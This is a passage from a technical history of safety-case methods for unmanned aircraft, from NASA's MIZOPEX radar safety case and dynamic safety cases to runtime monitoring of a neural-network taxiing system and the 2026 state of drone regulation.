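This answers the masking objection, but only if the reviewers catch the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. They give historical examples of both dangers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about the O-rings.

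### The lessons of the 2012 paper

The second joint paper, *Perspectives on software safety case development for unmanned aircraft*, appeared at a conference in Boston in June 2012. Its abstract lists three subjects: how to structure arguments that mix different kinds of reasoning, how comprehensible and trustworthy those arguments are, and what they imply for development and safety assurance. The abstract does not state the paper's conclusions, but the contractor report by Denney, Pai and Pohl records lessons on all three subjects from the Swift work.

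The researchers concluded that formal and informal evidence are complementary. For instance, the autopilot code contains a bank angle limit of 35 degrees and altitude limits of 100 and 50 feet for the landing flare. These values come from outside the software, and engineers have to justify them separately. The structure of a safety argument depends on its purpose. In the main safety case, the researchers separated arguments about specifications, code and inputs, but they joined these parts in the angle-of-attack example to show how the confidence calculation works.

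To make arguments easier to understand, Habli and the NASA researchers wanted software that could present the same safety case in different views, such as one for a project manager and another for a software engineer. A reviewer could also extract a list of every claim that relies on an expert's assertion. They also planned to generate explanations in ordinary prose. They expected the safety argument to influence what developers do and the confidence argument to influence how rigorously they do it.

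The lessons for development were more practical. The researchers had limited knowledge of aircraft, and difficulty getting time with experts slowed their work. They had linked only one of the safety-related system requirements to both their hazard analysis and the safety case. They thought the safety analysis needed to align with the flight team's existing development process so that each could inform the other.

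### Explicit arguments and aviation standards

According to its abstract, the 2012 paper also discusses aviation standards and process-based certification. Habli and colleagues had already addressed this subject in 2010, when they proposed their product argument to narrow the "large inductive gap" between following a software process and showing that the software has the required integrity.

Process-based certification also raises the question of confidence. Graydon's example is DO-178B, which requires developers to check the worst-case execution time, the longest a piece of software can take to run. Nobody can establish this time beyond all doubt, and some methods justify more confidence than others, so an assessor has to decide whether the chosen method is good enough.

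Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared prescriptive standards with explicit safety arguments in *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification* (2013), using an aircraft wheel braking system as their example, and found a role for both. Using the Swift's methods alongside DO-178C seems more realistic than replacing the standard with them. Developers could follow the standard for most of their work and use an explicit argument where they depart from it, for example to explain why a proof can replace certain tests.

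Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) called the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism of safety cases. They rejected other criticisms for relying on false premises, such as the idea that developers produce safety cases only at the end of development.

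## Safety cases that change during operation, 2013 to 2026

No regulator ruled on the Swift's safety case. Denney and Pai first took a safety case through FAA approval in 2013, for a NASA science mission in the Arctic. That safety case relied on assumptions about air traffic that the team could check only by flying. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a general method for keeping a safety case consistent with what happens in operation.

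### Radar in place of observers

The Arctic mission, MIZOPEX, sent two types of unmanned aircraft to measure the ocean and drifting ice north of Alaska. They first had to cross 16 nautical miles of American airspace, along a corridor one nautical mile wide. FAA policy normally required observers on the ground or in a chase aircraft to watch for other traffic. The team chose a ground-based air-defense radar instead because of the extreme weather and remote location. Denney, Pai and colleagues explain in *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations* that an applicant who replaced observers this way had to submit a safety case.

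The safety case had to show that the radar would detect other aircraft early enough to avoid them, and that the team had controlled any new hazards from relying on radar.

For the first claim, the team calculated how long an unmanned aircraft would take to escape the corridor. From the midpoint, 8 nautical miles from either end, it needed 411.4 seconds at 70 knots, plus 30 seconds if it had to turn around. An intruder flying at 250 knots would cover 30.65 nautical miles in those 441.4 seconds. With a one-mile margin, the team had to watch for traffic within 31.65 nautical miles of each end.

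The radar's specified range was 40.5 nautical miles, but flight tests with a light aircraft showed a range of only 33. This range was still enough at the southern end, where the radar stood, but it left the operator less time to decide. For an intruder flying straight at the radar at 250 knots, the spare distance fell from 8.85 to 1.35 nautical miles, or from about two minutes to 19 seconds. The team therefore sent aircraft through the corridor only when the radar showed clear airspace and no traffic seemed likely to arrive.

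The radar could not detect aircraft directly overhead, so observers checked the sky before takeoff. It also missed part of the area around the northern end. If a fast aircraft appeared from there, the unmanned aircraft would fly quickly to the nearest exit. The team considered such an intrusion very unlikely because the intruder would need permission from air traffic control to enter American airspace.

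The team identified five classes of hazard and 26 scenarios that could lead to a mid-air collision. It rated all five classes as high risk before mitigation, which it treated as unacceptable. Mitigation reduced four to medium, but the published table lists the remaining risk for the fifth, loss of the radar, as "High / Medium". If the radar failed while an aircraft was returning through the corridor, the aircraft would continue and the crew would alert air traffic control.

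The FAA approved the safety case. As far as Denney and colleagues knew, this was the first such approval for a non-military operation in American airspace. But they had submitted a report in the FAA's preferred format, and drew a GSN argument only afterwards to illustrate an alternative. They believed such diagrams are easier to understand, but acknowledged that this needed more research. The approval shows that the FAA accepted their risk analysis, but gives little indication of how the agency would have judged a York-style argument.

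### Drone traffic trials

The second approval was for trials of a traffic management system for small drones, which began in 2016. NASA wanted to fly a fleet at low altitude over sparsely populated land, beyond the pilots' sight, again using ground radar to detect other aircraft. The project needed a safety case to get FAA approval, according to slides by Denney and Pai (2017), *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance*.

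The main hazard in the slides is an encounter with a light aircraft that crosses the boundary of the area set aside for the drones. The mitigations include detecting and avoiding the other aircraft and, if necessary, ending the drone's flight. One claim, that ground surveillance can adequately detect and track intruders, needs support from the radar, from tracking signals that other aircraft broadcast, and from some way of covering the radar's blind cone.

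Denney and Pai describe this as the first approved civil safety case for flights beyond the pilot's sight that used ground-based detection in the national airspace. They describe the Arctic case as the first approved civil safety case of any kind. These claims seem to conflict, because the Arctic aircraft also crossed national airspace with radar in place of observers.

For this work the researchers used bow tie diagrams alongside GSN. A bow tie places a hazardous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the connecting lines represent measures that should stop one event from leading to the next. Engineers can assign a probability to each cause and barrier and calculate the risk of an accident, which they cannot do with a GSN diagram alone.

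### The dynamic safety case of 2015

The Arctic team had little data on local air traffic. It assumed, for example, that intruding aircraft would fly no faster than 250 knots and would not speed up significantly. Its safety plan therefore included recording traffic during the mission, correcting the assumptions and updating the safety case.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* turned this kind of follow-up into a repeating cycle. In a dynamic safety case, operational data change both the argument and people's confidence in it. The table applies the cycle to an assumption about traffic density.

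| Step | General task | Traffic density example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Find the uncertain points in the safety case and the data that would bear on them | The collision argument assumes that traffic stays below a certain limit |
| Monitor | Collect those data during operation | Radar counts the aircraft in the area |
| Analyze | Compare the data with the assumption and reassess confidence | The count exceeds the limit |
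| Respond | Change the argument, the system or the way people operate it | A rule withdraws the argument that rests on the assumption |

In a hypothetical example, a safety case assumes at most four other aircraft an hour, but the radar detects seven. The estimate of collision risk no longer applies, so the rule removes it and everything that depends on it. The claim that collision risk is acceptable is now unsupported, though flying at the higher density may still be safe. The operator can suspend flights, move them to quieter hours or produce a new analysis for seven aircraft an hour.

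The rule works only if someone has written the assumption down and chosen a limit that sensors can check. It would not reveal a hazard nobody had considered. If the limit were set too high, the argument would also stay unchanged after the risk had grown.

Dynamic safety cases were a proposal in 2015. The paper's abstract mentions an aviation example, principles and a lifecycle, and identifies what a formal version would need. Habli presented the idea the following month in a seminar at Mälardalen University in Sweden, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* (2015). His later slides link dynamic safety cases to autonomy and AI, which the abstract does not mention. He co-wrote a 2018 paper that applied the idea to self-adaptive software, which adjusts its own behavior as it runs.

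### Monitoring a neural network on the runway

Denney and Pai extended the idea to machine learning with Erfan Asaadi, a colleague at Ames. Their example was an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. A neural network with more than two million adjustable parameters estimates how far the nose wheel is from the runway centerline, and a conventional controller steers. The network may give wrong estimates for images unlike those it was trained on. In their 2019 paper, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, the three used a statistical method to estimate how large the network's errors might be.

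An accurate network will not keep the aircraft on the centerline if the controller steers badly, so Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, estimated confidence in the whole system, as the probability that the aircraft is actually within two meters of the centerline. They modeled the aircraft itself and fitted the model to flight simulator data, whereas the 2011 joint paper had modeled the argument and relied on subjective estimates that are hard to validate.

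This model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities from one moment to the next. The aircraft's position depends on its previous position and on the neural network's previous estimates, because those determined the steering. The model also uses the current camera image to estimate the position, unless a detector flags the image as unusual, in which case its estimate is less certain. The model can predict the position about two seconds ahead.

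The claim of safe taxiing no longer held if the model's estimated probability that the aircraft was more than two meters off was at least 30%. The researchers and their industrial partners chose this threshold by judgment, to keep the aircraft from leaving the runway without making it stop too often.

In one simulated test, under overcast skies at 12:15 p.m., a neural network trained on clear weather detected 1% of the cases in which the aircraft had strayed beyond the limit. The monitoring model detected 99%, but it also raised false alarms in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit. In clear weather at 11:45 a.m., the monitoring model detected 80% of the violations, compared with 20% for the neural network, and had a false alarm rate of 2%.

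The partners built the monitor into their system, which converted the monitor's output into commands to stop, slow down or continue. They also installed a display for the crew's safety observers. The monitor did not change the safety argument. Asaadi and colleagues thought the argument should change only between missions, since its main purpose is to convince people. They left linking live measurements to the argument for later work.

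### Connecting the argument to live data

AdvoCATE, the Ames toolset for assurance cases, was the natural place for that link. By 2020 it combined hazard analysis, GSN arguments, bow ties and records of evidence, and companies working on aerospace, self-driving cars, medical devices and cybersecurity had asked for it. Denney told NASA that a safety case should be "an active document you use to govern your activities". He also acknowledged that he and Pai had never evaluated safety cases themselves and needed to hear from people who make approval decisions.

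*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a set of meeting slides, shows AdvoCATE coloring parts of an argument green, orange or red as data arrive. Under the strict rules, one red sub-claim turns the claim above it red. This prevents strong evidence in one part of the argument from hiding a failure in another, which could happen with the averages used in the 2011 method. Under more permissive rules, the claim does not turn red if any other sub-claim is green, so the problem partly returns.

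Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, returned to autonomous taxiing to study practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance while the absence of accidents hides the growing risk. In their example, an airport wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner, so operators let an aircraft go farther off course before a safeguard disengages the neural network steering it.

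The calculation combines tests from before deployment with results from operation:

estimated reliability = (successful tests + successful operations) / (all tests + all operations)

The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests and then in 6 of 10 taxi operations, which lowers its estimated reliability from 0.75 to 30/42, or about 0.71. The failures also imply that runway markings were obscured more often than expected, so the researchers update their estimate of how often that happens.

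| Quantity | Before operation | After ten operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the safeguard | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Probability that markings are obscured | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Probability of leaving the side of the runway | 0.000016 | 0.000024 |

The accident risk is now 1.49 times the approved baseline but still in the same "low" category, so a regulator who saw only the category would miss the increase. The four failures also exceed the limit of two in ten operations that Denney and Pai had set for the safeguard. If operators then also delay emergency braking, the estimated risk rises to 0.00024, about 15 times the baseline and above the approved level, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

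These numbers are illustrative and not all consistent, since the baseline is already higher than the sample limit the paper derives for these conditions, one accident in 100,000 taxi operations. Ten operations are also few, and the formula assumes that the earlier tests represent real operation. Denney and Pai recognize that people may doubt such calculations for very rare events, and suggest that comparing risk with a baseline is a step toward answering that concern.

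A preliminary version of the tool ran in AdvoCATE. It imported data from simulations or sensors, calculated the indicators, and traced them to the claims and barriers they concerned. A table marked each indicator green or red. The prototype used only average values, so it did not show how uncertain the resulting risk was. The researchers had yet to develop a method for deciding how to revise the system and its safety case, or to fit the tool into aviation organizations' existing safety management.

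Other researchers have continued in the same direction. In 2023, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy of York derived requirements for monitoring from the safety argument. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (2024), Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues proposed connecting an assurance case to the software that people on the ground use to supervise a vehicle. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025), Buysse, Tloul and colleagues applied dynamic safety cases to robots that work beside people, but they wrote that practical applications "remain scarce".

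### Whether safety cases improve safety

While this work continued, Habli questioned whether safety cases had been shown to be worthwhile. With Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins, he warned that the field risked "a crisis of legitimacy". They found almost no research on whether the money and effort that go into a safety case would do more good elsewhere. The main study of effectiveness, from 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes.

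Their criticism applies to the Ames work too. FAA approval shows that a safety case persuaded a regulator, not that it made the flights safer. Habli and colleagues suggest that writing a safety case by hand could help because it makes engineers understand their system better, so automation may remove part of the benefit. They also consider it plausible that too much formality and automation would hinder communication and hide uncertainties that are hard to formalize. Confirmation bias could persist in a dynamic safety case, because the people who write it also choose what to monitor and could keep collecting data that support its conclusion.

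Still, weak evidence for safety cases does not show that they have no benefit. Most other safety activities also lack good evidence, since accidents are rare and companies seldom share data or pay for controlled comparisons. In practice, the choice depends on whether an alternative would work better. Prescriptive standards are a credible alternative, but a new kind of aircraft may have no standard that fits it.

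Habli and colleagues expect the value of an explicit argument to depend on the system. They hypothesize that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner but would reduce software-related safety events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis itself. They outline a study that would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log and the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would first check how well engineers understood the software's part in hazards, then count safety events over five years of operation. The Arctic submission probably resembles the hazard log more than the GSN case. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the full study would be expensive and consider observing real projects more practical.

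### Rules and standards in late 2026

In early December 2026, the United States still had no general rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA's final version, known as Part 108, was still under federal review as a December deadline approached. Badgi (2026) argued in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the proposal could make such flights routine for deliveries, inspections and emergency response, provided its safety design was right. A general rule would reduce the need for each operator to build a special case, as NASA had to for its trials.

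The European Union already has a general procedure for drone operations that pose a moderate risk. Operators assess the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, usually with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The result determines which safety objectives they must meet and how strong their evidence must be. National authorities then decide whether to authorize the operation. Like the Arctic safety case, this approach focuses on a particular operation in a particular place. It does not require a GSN argument.

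Machine learning is harder to fit into existing aviation standards. Developers who follow DO-178C trace requirements to code, but no line of code in a trained neural network corresponds to a requirement such as recognizing a faded centerline. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works with them, and left more advanced automation for later. An aircraft that taxis without a pilot's input may well fall into that more advanced category. For autonomous products more generally, Asaadi and colleagues saw a growing consensus in favor of assurance cases, and cited UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard.
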